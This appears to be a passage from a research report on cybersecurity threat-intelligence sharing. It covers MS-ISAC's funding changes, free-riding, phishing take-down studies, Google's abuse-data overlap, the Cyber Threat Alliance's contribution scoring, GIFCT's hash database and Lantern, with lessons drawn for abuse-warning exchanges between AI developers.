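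Members that couldn't pay the fee may still have valued the service highly, so the loss of 70% of members doesn't show that they all thought it was worth less than the price. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Other states had already passed their budgets for the year when the fees arrived. A few members do seem to have left because they thought the service wasn't worth the price. Kentucky, for example, left after a review found that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". John Gilligan, who heads the Center for Internet Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that keeping almost half the states was a "huge success" under the circumstances.

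The count of members can also understate how many organizations could use the center, because a city in a state with a statewide membership still has to sign up for itself. GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* reports that the Texas membership covers more than 6,000 public bodies through November 2026. That is more than the center's total membership in June.

The old figure of 18,574 members probably overstated how many organizations used the center. Gilligan's staff began by removing members that had neither paid nor canceled and that used few of the center's services. The center's automated feeds have grown to just over 7,500 subscribers, which suggests that more than half of the old members never loaded its indicators directly into their security systems. Organizations also had other reasons to join. Insurers, for example, consider membership, so a town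 might join to get cheaper coverage and then ignore the alerts.

The center's data collection has shrunk much less than its membership. In June 2026, it was still receiving data from roughly 400,000 devices with its security software and nearly 1,100 sensors that watch networks for intrusions. Gilligan reported only slight dips. If that is right, most of the members that left had been contributing little of this data, and leaving harmed them much more than it harmed the center's data collection.

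In 2022, by contrast, AIS lost most of its indicators when one agency left. The comparison suggests that keeping its few large contributors matters more to a sharing program than having many members.

This evidence warrants caution because the Center for Internet Security is selling memberships and wants buyers to believe that the data is as good as ever. The June figures may also be too early, because the center promised to honor existing contracts for paid sensors until they expired and to allow renewals only for organizations that had bought a membership. Some sensors still running in June may therefore have belonged to organizations that will have to buy a membership or give them up.

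Non-members can still read the center's security advisories, typically within 72 hours of members, and its public reports about two weeks after members. They also get a free feed of indicators, but these come from open sources or no longer turn up in members' cases. The center is therefore partly a club good, and the fee mostly buys speed and detail. A two-week delay amounts to exclusion for a phishing domain that the attacker will abandon the same afternoon, but a description of the attacker's methods may still be useful by then.

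Some federal money may come back. *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a Senate proposal in June to resume federal support. State and local governments can also now spend federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC membership fees, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. One advantage of grants over the old arrangement is that each government has to decide whether membership is a better use of the money than, say, replacing old computers. However, a small town needs someone with the time to apply.

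### Three ways of not contributing

People who complain about free-riding in ISACs often mean different problems. An organization may never join, may join and contribute nothing, or may contribute material that helps nobody.

Organizations often do not join even when the service is free or subsidized. In October 2022, about 15 organizations were using CISA's Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which compared their network traffic with classified and unclassified indicators. CISA planned to retire the service partly because so few organizations used it. The Department of Energy offers a monitoring program to more than 3,000 electricity, oil and gas operators, but only 68 had joined by June 2022.

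That second figure is only about 2% of those eligible, but the electric utilities in the program served more than 80% of US electricity customers, according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2021). The large utilities had joined and the small ones had not. The 80% is more useful for judging whether the program would notice a campaign against the national grid, though the 2% might matter more to someone who runs a rural electricity cooperative.

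An organization that stays out of a members-only pool isn't strictly free-riding, because it receives none of the shared information. But the members still miss whatever it would have reported. The usual remedies are to lower the price, simplify the technology or tell people that the service exists.

The economic models mainly describe organizations that join without contributing, and the clearest example is the 243 AIS participants that contributed nothing in 2018. Lower prices and more advertising would probably make this problem worse, since they attract organizations that want to read what others share. AIS, for example, grew by 142% between 2016 and 2018, but the number of contributors reached only nine.

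Contributions of little use are harder to spot, because a source that sends a lot of data looks like a good contributor. In 2024, MS-ISAC reviewed its sources and found that some federal ones supplied more than 35% of the data it took in, but on average less than 2% of that data was both unique and shareable. The rest was old or copied from elsewhere. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, which describes the review, says that removing or restricting such sources also reduced false alarms.

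The same data may have been circulating, which would partly explain why so little of what came back was new. The Center for Internet Security, which was arguing for its own value, says that most of the intelligence CISA sent to state and local governments had originally come from MS-ISAC. If so, the government cut off MS-ISAC for duplicating federal programs that relied on it for much of their material.

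Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a quota of 100 indicators a month would lead some non-contributing participants to leave AIS and others to copy addresses from a public list. A quota might still help in a center whose members all have their own investigators, but AIS's membership was much more varied.

### When a silent member is not a free-rider

Defenders of members that share nothing point out that many have nothing to report. One of the bodies that GAO interviewed said that operators in its sector often have 10 to 15 employees and few or no cybersecurity staff. A water company of that size may learn of an attack only when its screens go dark, and it won't have captured the malware for others to study. CISA officials also said that an operator with little money may sensibly replace its vulnerable equipment before spending anything on sharing.

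ISACs may exist partly to protect members that have little intelligence to contribute. In June 2026, MS-ISAC had 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, and it gave 254 of them free or discounted membership. It would make little sense to subsidize small members and then expel them for not discovering new malware. FS-ISAC similarly makes allowances for small banks and credit unions that choose to receive only the most critical warnings.

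Members can also contribute without writing anything. If a school district lets MS-ISAC put a sensor on its network, the center learns about attacks on the district even if no employee posts to a forum. The district would look like a free rider in a count of members who submit reports, though it may supply more useful data than a city whose staff forward news articles. Members who pay dues also contribute, because the money pays for the analysts who turn other members' reports into alerts.

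Sensors may be the most practical answer to free-riding among organizations like these. A member decides to share once, when it installs the sensor, rather than after every attack, when it is busy and embarrassed. But someone has to pay for the sensors. The federal government bought about 200 of MS-ISAC's intrusion sensors, and members bought the rest.

The defense is much weaker for large organizations. A federal department or a major bank almost certainly sees attacks that smaller ones would want to know about, so years of silence from it are more likely to be a choice. Size is only a rough guide, though, because a large, well-protected organization may stop most attacks without looking into who sent them. A better test would be to take break-ins that later became public and check whether each affected member had warned the others, and how soon. FS-ISAC and MS-ISAC could each do this with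 their own records and publish the result without naming anyone.

Silent members also add risk, because each additional reader might leak a report. Some federal agencies told DHS that they were willing to share with American companies but worried about the foreign participants in the public AIS feed. Others would share only with fellow agencies. Opening a pool to more organizations that mainly need protection may therefore make its best-informed members less willing to contribute.

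AIS keeps a separate collection for federal agencies, and MS-ISAC delays its public reports by two weeks. Both arrangements let cautious contributors take part without sharing everything with everyone, but they also mean that the least protected organizations get less information or get it later.

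## Measurements of whether shared threat data helps

Participation records show who sends indicators to a pool, but not whether the indicators protect anyone. Measuring that requires knowing which threats a defender missed because nobody shared them, and defenders can't report threats they missed. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, who studied phishing at the University of Cambridge, could measure it because two competing companies had each given them a list of phishing websites that it didn't share with the other.

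### Take-down firms that kept their lists private

Banks hire take-down firms to remove websites that imitate them. When a firm finds a fake site aimed at a client, it asks the hosting company to remove it. It also finds sites aimed at its competitors' clients, but nobody pays it to remove those. The firms accepted lists of phishing sites from anyone but seldom gave their own to competitors, because a more complete list was a selling point.

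Moore (2008), in *Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks*, compared the lists of two such firms, A and B, for the last three months of 2007. Moore added sites from PhishTank, a public list that volunteers compile, and repeatedly checked whether each site was still online. The combined data showed which sites each firm knew about, when it learned of them and how long they stayed online.

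| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Client banks that phishers imitated | 53 | 66 |
| Sites imitating those banks | 7,106 | 2,178 |
| Sites the firm never learned of | 2,219 (31%) | 115 (5%) |
| Sites the firm learned of after someone else | 2,225 (31%) | 80 (4%) |
| Average lifetime when only the firm knew of the site | 13 hours | 16 hours |
| Average lifetime when the firm learned of it late | 51 hours | 31 hours |
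| Average lifetime when the firm never learned of it | 112 hours | 43 hours |
| Estimated cost to its banks of not sharing | $62 million | $0.8 million |

Sites that A never learned of lasted, on average, more than eight times as long as those only A knew about. A few very long-lived sites raise these averages, but the medians also differ, at 20 hours for the sites A missed and zero for those only A knew about. The median is zero because at least half of the sites known only to A were already offline when Moore began checking them. Of the sites A missed, 12.5% lasted more than a week, compared with 3.2% of those it knew about.

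Moore and Clayton later repeated the analysis with six months of data in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008). Phishing sites lasted about five days longer when a firm never learned of them and about two days longer when it learned of them late, according to Moore and Clayton's summary in the Light Blue Touchpaper post *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*. They estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk.

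This evidence is unusually direct because the firms were real rivals that did the same work for the same kind of client, and the outcome was how long criminals had to collect passwords rather than how many indicators someone sent. For most of the sites A missed, someone else already had the address, and A had a client who would have wanted A to act.

This still wasn't an experiment, so the sites A missed may have been harder to remove for some other reason, such as a hosting company that ignored complaints. Clayton and Moore (2008) partly address this in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”* with figures for a brand owner. On free web-hosting services, sites the owner knew about lasted four hours on average, compared with 115 hours for the others. On hacked computers, the averages were 3.5 and 104 hours. The type of hosting therefore doesn't explain the gap, though individual hosts within each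 type may have differed. Some of the sites A missed may also have been on PhishTank's public list, where A could have found them without B's help.

The dollar figures are much rougher than the lifetimes. Moore assumed that each site caught 8.5 victims a day after detection and that each victim lost $572, an estimate from the research firm Gartner. On those assumptions, a site that survived 98 hours longer because A didn't know about it caught 35 more victims, who lost about $20,000 in total. These estimates are too high if old phishing sites attract few visitors. *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, by Moore, Clayton and Stern, examined that possibility by comparing the sites with records of spam. New spam was still advertising about 60% of the sites that were alive after a month, according to Threatpost. Old sites therefore remained dangerous, but this doesn't confirm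 the figure of 8.5 victims a day.

### Who would have gained from an exchange

Almost all of the estimated loss fell on A's banks. In the six-month data, sharing would have saved them $163 million and B's banks $3.5 million. B had little to gain from an exchange, like the much better-informed firm in the economic models, which shares almost nothing with a weaker one.

B may not have been much better at finding sites, however. Clayton and Moore acknowledge that B's list might simply have resembled their own. B also had smaller clients, which phishers imitated less often. A bank targeted by fewer than ten sites may find and report them all itself. For A's clients targeted by more than 1,000 sites each, outsiders were the first or only ones to find about 65% of the sites. Big banks therefore had the most to gain from sharing, and they were also the clients with the most influence over the firms.

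Moore and Clayton wanted the banks to use that influence to make the firms share. AI developers have no equivalent client for most misuse, because the victims usually aren't their customers.

Eric Olson of Cyveillance, a take-down firm, objected that forced sharing would make protection worse. Finding phishing sites takes a lot of staff and technology, and Olson argued that the best firms would leave the business if they had to give the results to weaker competitors. In their reply on Light Blue Touchpaper, Moore and Clayton agreed that free-riding was a concern but doubted that it would drive out all the best firms. Moore had already pointed out that a firm must still look for sites that imitate its own clients, and that passing on the others it finds takes little extra effort.

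Their answer is plausible, but the data can't show whether it is correct. The study measured what sharing would have saved if both firms had kept searching as hard as before. Gordon and colleagues' model predicts that firms cut their own spending when they receive other firms' information. To test that, Moore and Clayton would have needed to observe the firms after they began sharing, but the firms continued to refuse to share.

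### What six Google services could learn from each other

A phishing site that imitates a bank threatens that bank whoever finds it, but it is less obvious that someone who sends spam through one online service will also abuse another. Thomas, Amira and colleagues tested this in *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (2016), using 45 million internet addresses that six Google services had linked to abuse over two weeks in April 2015. The abuse included spam sent to Gmail, fake "likes" on YouTube, mass registration of fake accounts and failed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs.

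Only 6% of the addresses attacked two or more services within a day, but some of those were very active. An average service could have caught 14% of its abusive traffic by using addresses that the other services reported. The benefit varied widely. Addresses that had failed CAPTCHAs accounted for 43% of fake account registrations, while Gmail could have caught at most 13% of its spam by using any one other service's reports.

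The 43% is less useful than it looks because ordinary people fail CAPTCHAs too. When Thomas and colleagues counted only addresses that failed more than 90% of their attempts, the share of fake accounts caught fell to 10%. Google could therefore catch more fake accounts only by also flagging many innocent people.

Blocking every reported address would have shut out too many legitimate users. Of the abusive addresses, 62% also carried legitimate traffic, often because many people in an office or on a mobile network shared one address. Blocking addresses based on another service's reports could have turned away up to 16% of the legitimate users signing up for new accounts. The true figure may be lower, since some of those users may have been abusers Google hadn't detected. Thomas and colleagues recommended that services instead use the reports as one input to their own detection systems, much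 as a company might treat another company's warning as a reason to investigate.

Shared addresses also go out of date quickly. Two-thirds of the addresses were abusive on only one of the 14 days, and a device that was online every day used an average of 20 different addresses over the two weeks.

To see how false positives and delay combine, suppose Company A sends Company B a list of 1,000 addresses that abused Company A's service today, and that the list follows the same patterns as Google's data.

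- If Company B could use the list at once, it could block 380 addresses without affecting anyone else. The other 620 also have innocent users.
- If the list arrives a day late, at most 340 of the 1,000 addresses are still in use for abuse. If these are as likely as the rest to be purely abusive, only 129 are both still active and safe to block.
- The 660 that have gone quiet aren't harmless to block, because an internet provider may already have given some of them to other customers.

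A one-day delay therefore cuts the useful part of the list by two-thirds and increases the number of innocent people it affects. Distillation campaigns would probably be even harder to block this way, because a banned account's replacement may come from a different address.

These figures come from a setting that made sharing easier in some respects. Google owned all six services, so no lawyer had to approve an exchange between competitors, and one team could convert the reports into a common form. But the services were quite different from each other, whereas Claude and ChatGPT do much the same things. Someone banned from one has an obvious reason to try the other, so the overlap between their abusers may be larger than 6%. No outsider can check this without both companies' records. Thomas and colleagues also accepted each service's judgment of what was abusive, as members of a real exchange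 would have to.

### Two explanations for low overlap

Lists of threats from different organizations usually have little in common, even when the organizations watch the same criminals. For *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 lists of internet addresses and eight lists of malicious files between December 2017 and July 2018. Some were public, some were for sale, and some came from members of Facebook's ThreatExchange. In four of the six categories of address, including malware and spam, over 97% of entries appeared on only one list. The overlap was greater for addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses, but 73% of those entries were still unique. The pattern was largely the same in data the team had collected from most of these lists in 2016.

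Paid services don't solve this. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading vendors and found almost no overlap between their indicators, or between theirs and those on four large free lists. Even for the 22 threat actors that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When both vendors listed an indicator, the slower one did so a month later on average.

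One explanation for the low overlap is that the sources complement each other. A vendor with many customers in European banking sees different attacks from one that mostly serves American hospitals, so a defender who gets both lists learns almost twice as much. If so, low overlap is an argument for sharing. A less hopeful explanation is that each source covers so little of the threat that even together they miss most of it, and neither can be used to confirm the other's reports.

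A small overlap between two lists doesn't show whether they miss most threats or just cover different ones. Suppose two lists contain 100 malicious domains each and have three in common. If each list is a random sample of all malicious domains, the overlap suggests that each contains about 3% of the total. That puts the total at 100 × 100 ÷ 3, or about 3,300, of which the two lists together would miss 94%. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch. But if one source watches only banks and the other only hospitals, the lists could share only three domains even if together they contained all 197 malicious domains in existence.

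Li and colleagues checked the lists of scanning addresses against independent data from a "telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Nobody has much reason to contact an unused address, so a computer that tries many of them is probably scanning. In three months, the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The lists contained about 425,000, and 85% of those also appeared in the telescope data. Most of the listed addresses were therefore probably scanners, but all the lists together covered less than 2% of the scanning addresses the telescope recorded.

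The 2% figure probably makes coverage look worse than it is, because one scanning device can use many addresses and be counted many times in the telescope's total. But even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the lists covered only about 10%. For scanning, then, the less hopeful explanation is mostly right about coverage, but unconfirmed entries are not usually mistakes.

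There is no such telescope for a targeted break-in or a quiet account on ChatGPT, so reports of them are harder to check. The largest file list in Li and colleagues' data, from ThreatExchange, shows the problem. It held 944,257 file fingerprints, of which more than 99.99% appeared on no other list. Li and colleagues looked up a sample on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus products. Of the sample, 12% were flagged as malicious by at least one product, half were on VirusTotal but unflagged, and the rest weren't there. The list may have contained threats specific to Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions, that antivirus companies didn't look for. It may also have contained many harmless files. A company deciding whether to block the listed files would have had no easy way to tell whether they were harmful.

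Some entries were plainly wrong. Li and colleagues found the addresses of very popular websites on 21 of the 47 lists. One malware list included a Dropbox address, and another included a GitHub address. A company that blocked everything on those lists would have cut its staff off from their files. The file lists included the Windows calculator, perhaps because malware had hidden inside a running copy of it. Very few entries were this obviously harmless, but one can be enough to make a company turn off automatic blocking.

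AI developers should expect low overlap too, because each mostly sees its own users. This strengthens the case for exchanging warnings, since most of what Anthropic sends would be new to OpenAI. For the same reason, OpenAI usually couldn't confirm a warning from what it already knew.

### Volunteers during the pandemic

One way to deal with doubtful reports is to check each of them against an established source before passing it on, as the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition did on a large scale. According to APNIC's *Cooperating and defending against COVID-19 scammers* (2020), the coalition formed on March 9, 2020, as a temporary group to fight criminals who were exploiting the pandemic, and it published a free list of malicious sites for anyone to block. With over 4,000 members, it was the largest volunteer group of its kind that researchers had tracked.

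*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that members supplied little of the coalition's list, which came mostly from existing industry sources. Many of the domains that members submitted never reached the list because they failed the coalition's automatic check against VirusTotal. This check kept false positives low but favored threats that antivirus companies already recognized. As a result, the list consisted largely of ordinary phishing and similar abuse that other defenders were already dealing with.

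The COVID-19 part of the list was more valuable. Existing detection systems had already flagged only 25.1% of those domains when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of domains on the whole list. A group that concentrates on a new threat can apparently add a lot if its checks don't filter out the new material. If AI developers accepted a warning only when a second company had seen the same actor, they would lose many useful warnings.

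A large membership can also hide how few people contribute. On PhishTank, where volunteers submit suspected sites and vote on whether they are fake, Moore found that a small number of users contributed far more than the rest. This left the votes open to manipulation, because a criminal would need to imitate or mislead only a few very active users. Voting was also slower than having a company check the sites itself.

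Evidence that shared data stops attacks is still rare. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016), in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, wrote that researchers had done little to quantify the benefits of sharing. Jin, Kim and colleagues, in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024), still described such studies as limited. They collected about 6 million items in the STIX format from public sources and examined their volume, timeliness, coverage and quality. These are all properties of the data, and even a new, prompt and correct indicator prevents nothing if no defender uses it. The material that ISAC members exchange privately may also be better or worse than what is public.

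### Whether recipients can act

Security teams that pay for threat intelligence seem to care less about coverage than researchers do. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals for *A different cup of TI* and found that small volume and poor coverage bothered them less than earlier research had assumed. Their teams were short of analysts' time, so they preferred intelligence that fitted easily into their work. They also judged it mostly by informal impressions, so some may not have known how much their vendor missed.

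Their preference makes sense when a team can't check everything. Suppose a team can examine 50 accounts a day. One shared list matches 1,000 accounts, 100 of them abusive, and another matches 50 accounts, 25 of them abusive. The team can check the short list in a day and stop all 25 abusive accounts. The long list would take 20 days and turn up only about five abusive accounts a day. If abusers abandon their accounts after a week, the team will find only about 35 of the 100 on the long list, after seven days of work.

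Moore's data on a gang known as rock-phish showed that a recipient also needs a reason to act. Each of the gang's domains could imitate up to 25 banks at once, so a firm that got one suspended protected all of those banks. Firms A and B tracked the domains continuously but tried to remove them only when the gang was attacking their own clients. Domains that appeared on days when the gang was attacking clients of both firms lasted 41 hours on average, compared with 141 hours for those that appeared on days when it was attacking neither firm's clients.

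Most of those idle days fell in December, so holidays or a change in the gang's methods may explain part of the difference. But both firms had much of the information they needed and no client paying them to use it. An AI developer warned about a scammer is in a similar position, because acting on the warning will compete with work its customers pay for.

AI could make the shortage of analysts' time worse, because a model can write warnings much faster than people can check them. An AI company can close an account in minutes once it is sure that the user is abusing its service, but becoming sure takes longer. If Anthropic used Claude to produce 5,000 warnings about suspicious accounts, OpenAI would still have to decide which accounts belonged to criminals.

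## Threat exchanges among competing technology companies

A sharing group can discourage that kind of flood by grading what its members send. The Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members sell competing security products, does this and can expel a company that sends too little. Two other exchanges connect online services that, like AI developers, look for abuse by their own users. One is a database of terrorist images and videos, and the other, Lantern, carries warnings about child sexual exploitation. Both put less pressure on members to contribute than the alliance does, but they publish more about how they work.

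### How the Cyber Threat Alliance scores contributions

Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec formed the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) informally in 2014. It became a non-profit in February 2017, with Cisco and Check Point as additional founders. *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, recalls that in 2014 security companies guarded their threat intelligence closely and direct competitors almost never worked together.

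Like the phishing take-down firms, they seemed to be protecting a selling point. But Michael Daniel, the alliance's chief executive, says in Palo Alto Networks' *The Challenge of Cybersecurity Frenemies and Collaboration* (2025) that virtually nobody makes money from indicators alone. Customers pay for a firewall that uses a list of bad addresses well, and for a vendor that understands their industry. Finding phishing sites was much of what the take-down firms sold, so they had less else to compete on.

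The founders still expected some members to free-ride. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) explains that in many sharing groups the large companies supply most of the intelligence while the small ones take more than they give, which causes resentment. The alliance therefore told every member to contribute daily or leave.

Later that year, the rule required members to earn at least 10,000 points a day, according to Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it’s good to share* (2017). An algorithm awarded five points for each "observable", such as a file or internet address, that was new to the alliance. It awarded ten for each piece of context, such as which group was probably behind the malware or which industry it targeted. A member could reach 10,000 points with 2,000 new addresses and no context, or with 286 new addresses that each came with three pieces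 of context.

These weights encourage members to explain what they send. But as Daniel described it, the algorithm rewarded new and well-described material whether or not it was correct. A harmless address that nobody had listed before would earn five points. Malware authors also change their files constantly, so a vendor could earn a day's points from 2,000 slightly different copies of one program, even if none of them appeared again.

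A quota like this can in principle invite low-value submissions. The alliance's members are better placed than most to notice them, because they build the shared data into their own products and employ people who can recognize bad data. Daniel also planned to refine the algorithm as the alliance learned what members found useful. A pool can also fill with low-value data without a quota. In a chapter of *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030*, edited by Ertan, Floyd and colleagues (2020), Daniel and Joshua Kenway cite a US government finding that, of 11,447 indicators the Department of Homeland Security had submitted to AIS, only two or three were malicious and related to cyber incidents.

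The alliance later made its requirement weekly. In SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar*, Daniel says that the bylaws require each company to submit a certain amount of data a week, which the alliance grades. A weekly total suits a vendor whose discoveries come in bursts. Daniel didn't give the new amount, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule has become stricter.

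### What the alliance's figures show

The alliance had 12 members in October 2017, and Daniel said another 20 or 30 were at various stages of joining. By the time of the SC Media interview it had 26, so many of those companies never joined or later left. It is still recruiting, and Ikusi (2026), a company that focuses on Mexico and Latin America, announced in September that it had become an affiliate member.

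Neil Jenkins wrote in CyberScoop that members shared more than 3.5 million indicators a month. If 26 members had each met the 2017 requirement with bare indicators, they would have sent about 1.6 million in 30 days. Some members therefore probably sent far more than required, which suggests that the quota mostly affects the smallest contributors. This inference is rough because the requirement may have risen and Jenkins's total may include indicators that earned no points.

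Much of the data is new to the companies that receive it. *Leveling Up* (Daniel, 2018) reports that in February 2017 many members found 40% to 50% of what they received was new to them, and that by 2018 all members had received something new. These vendors therefore already had about half of the material, a much larger overlap than researchers have found between most threat lists. This may be because big security companies protect so many customers that they encounter the same attacks.

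There is less evidence on whether the data stops attacks. Palo Alto Networks reports that one shared sample allowed a member to protect 29 organizations before attackers reached them. The alliance's favorite example is WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017. Security companies assumed it was arriving by email, and each thought it had just not found the emails yet. When Daniel got the members on a call, they learned that none of them had found any. They started looking elsewhere, and Daniel estimates that this cut 24 to 72 hours from the response.

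WannaCry supports the case for getting rivals to talk, but it does little to support the quota, because the useful information was that nobody had found any emails, and the algorithm could not award points for that.

The alliance has never expelled a member for free-riding or rejected an applicant for failing to meet its criteria. The threat of expulsion may deter free-riding, or the sharing requirement may be easy to meet. Companies with little to contribute probably don't apply, either. The ISAO Standards Organization, which describes sharing groups for prospective members, says that every member must be able to connect to the alliance's platform and meet a minimum sharing requirement. Most businesses could not meet these conditions.

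Daniel and Kenway think most businesses should not exchange technical indicators. They would leave that to security vendors, telecommunications companies and other firms with strong technical teams, while a medium-sized manufacturer would hire one of those vendors and read occasional warnings. They also say that people in the industry believe only a small share of members contribute actively, even in the most successful ISACs. The alliance is therefore good evidence that competing specialists will accept a rule requiring contributions, but it doesn't show that such a rule would have made the 243 silent participants in AIS contribute.

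Apart from any penalty, a weekly sharing quota gives executives a reason to insist on sharing. Daniel says that sharing is typically somebody's fifth or sixth priority and that it happens when an executive insists on it.

AI developers would need a different scoring system. Under the 2017 algorithm, a developer reporting the 24,000 fraudulent accounts from the distillation campaigns against Claude could have earned 120,000 points, enough for 12 days. A developer reporting one customer writing malware for a water plant, with an email address and six pieces of context, would have earned 65 points.

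### The counter-terrorism database

Four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, when the Islamic State was using social media to recruit and spread propaganda. Its members share hashes of terrorist content through a shared database. A platform that finds a video celebrating an attack can compute the video's hash, label the hash and add it to the database. Other platforms compare the hashes of their users' uploads with those in the database. Some hashes match only identical files, while perceptual hashes also match cropped or compressed copies.

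The database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). They represented about 408,000 distinct items, roughly 330,000 images and 78,000 videos. The database contains no information about users, so it protects privacy better than a list of accounts would, but platforms can't use it to detect when a banned recruiter opens a new account.

To join GIFCT, a platform must ban terrorist activity in its public rules, be able to handle reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit publicly to human rights. It must also be interested in new technical tools and support civil society groups that challenge extremism. None of the criteria requires it to add hashes to GIFCT's shared database. GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024. Its list of those using the database or connecting to it had 24 names, but three of them, Meta, Facebook and Instagram,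 belong to the same company.

GIFCT also alerts members when an attack is likely to produce violent footage online. It sent seven of these alerts in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Anthropic was one of seven platforms that joined GIFCT in 2025. The alerts may help an AI developer more than the hashes do, because a chatbot writes new text each time, which won't match a known file. Hashes could still identify a propaganda image that a user uploads.

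GIFCT's published figures mostly describe what is in the database. They don't include how much terrorist content each member removed because of another member's hash, which one would need to know to judge whether the sharing works.

### Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety online, launched Lantern in 2023. Unlike the counter-terrorism database, Lantern includes information about people. The group's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 "signals" from that year. Most were web addresses and hashes, 6,941 were account details, and others were keywords or prompts for AI image generators.

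One case began when police asked Meta for help investigating an adult who was producing abuse material. Meta found signs of a wider network and shared what it knew through Lantern. Block, a payments company, then found 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service, and Microsoft found several on Xbox. The payments would have been hard to recognize as suspicious without Meta's information. Police later made several arrests and confirmed that Meta's information had contributed.

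To join Lantern, a company must sign a legal agreement and show that it has a trained team to investigate signals by hand. By the end of 2025, Lantern had 28 technology companies and three financial institutions as members. The Tech Coalition expects all members to contribute regularly but gives newcomers time to prepare. A company can contribute by sharing signals, commenting on other companies' signals or reporting what it did with them.

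This definition is looser than the Cyber Threat Alliance's. Twenty-three of the 31 companies met it, but only 15 shared any signals. The other eight can still help by telling senders whether their signals were useful, which senders otherwise have no way to learn.

The Tech Coalition also names the eight companies that did not yet contribute regularly: Adobe, Cloudflare, Depop, OnlyFans, Patreon, Quora, Yubo and Zoom. The number of companies that met the standard rose from 12 in 2024 to 23 in 2025. Only five companies joined that year, according to the Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review*, so at least six of the additional contributors must have been existing members. Publicity may have encouraged some of them, but the Tech Coalition was also helping companies work out how to take part.

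Lantern's results are harder to interpret. The table compares the 2025 figures with those for 2024, which come partly from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Companies that reported outcomes | 9 | 21 |
| Accounts that recipients acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses they blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
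| Pieces of content they acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

More than twice as many companies reported outcomes in 2025, but the number of accounts fell by 69%. The Tech Coalition warns that such changes partly reflect how companies process signals and count results, and that the figures are a minimum because reporting is voluntary. It also acknowledges that members shared fewer account details than before and that some signals were about old activity. A change in how one large company counts results could explain most of the drop, but there is no breakdown by company to confirm this.

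Recipients probably don't use most of what they receive. Only five companies had connected their own systems to Lantern, while 22 used its web interface and four had no access yet. One person spending a minute on each of the year's signals would need about eight years of full-time work.

Lantern has received little from AI developers so far. Members shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 327 in 2024, but social media companies supplied all of them. Most were links to services that use AI to make fake nude images. The Tech Coalition planned to set up a group in 2026 for companies that offer AI services.

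### When one company's mistake reaches all the others

A wrong decision normally affects one service, and a user who loses an account there can still use another. But a shared database can copy the mistake to every member of the exchange.

A false listing could spread fastest in the Cyber Threat Alliance. Members' copies of the data update every five minutes by default, and Jenkins writes that members can use the data to protect customers worldwide within minutes. If one vendor wrongly listed an address belonging to Dropbox, for example, several others could block it for their customers before anyone noticed. Members build the data into their products themselves, so a careful member would first check it for addresses of popular websites.

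A hash in the counter-terrorism database doesn't show why someone posted a file. If a human rights group uploads an attacker's video as evidence of a crime and an admirer uploads the same video as a tribute, the hashes are identical. This matters because about three-quarters of the database's behavioral labels are for "glorification of terrorist acts", which often depends on what the person posting the video says about it.

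GIFCT replies that adding a hash doesn't trigger action on another platform and that each member applies its own rules. This is a safeguard if someone at the second platform watches the video. But GIFCT also says it doesn't dictate how members use hashes, so a member can remove every match automatically.

Members can mark a hash as wrong, but they rarely do. At the end of 2024, only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, and nearly all of it was agreement. If 1% of the 408,000 items were there by mistake, only about 80 of those 4,080 items would have any feedback at the same rate. Checking a hash later can also be impossible, because GIFCT doesn't store the original files, nobody can turn a hash back into a video, and the platform that submitted it may have deleted its copy to comply with privacy law.

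A mistake in Lantern could do the most damage, because it can attach an accusation of child abuse to an innocent person. If a criminal hijacked someone's account, the owner might lose an Instagram account, then a gaming account and then a way to receive wages. The Tech Coalition hired BSR, a consultancy, to examine Lantern's effect on human rights. When BSR reviewed Lantern's expansion to payment companies, it treated access to financial services as necessary for other rights. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* describes a related concern, raised in a discussion, that many industries now interested in sharing signals lack the technology sector's experience with human rights.

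Lantern has stricter safeguards than the other two exchanges. The sender must review the evidence by hand before uploading a signal, and the recipient must investigate and find a violation of its own rules before acting. When the suspected abuser is a child, the Tech Coalition helps the sender limit the signal to the company directly concerned. AI developers could limit warnings about accounts they are unsure about in the same way, since a warning sent to one company can do less harm than one sent to 30.

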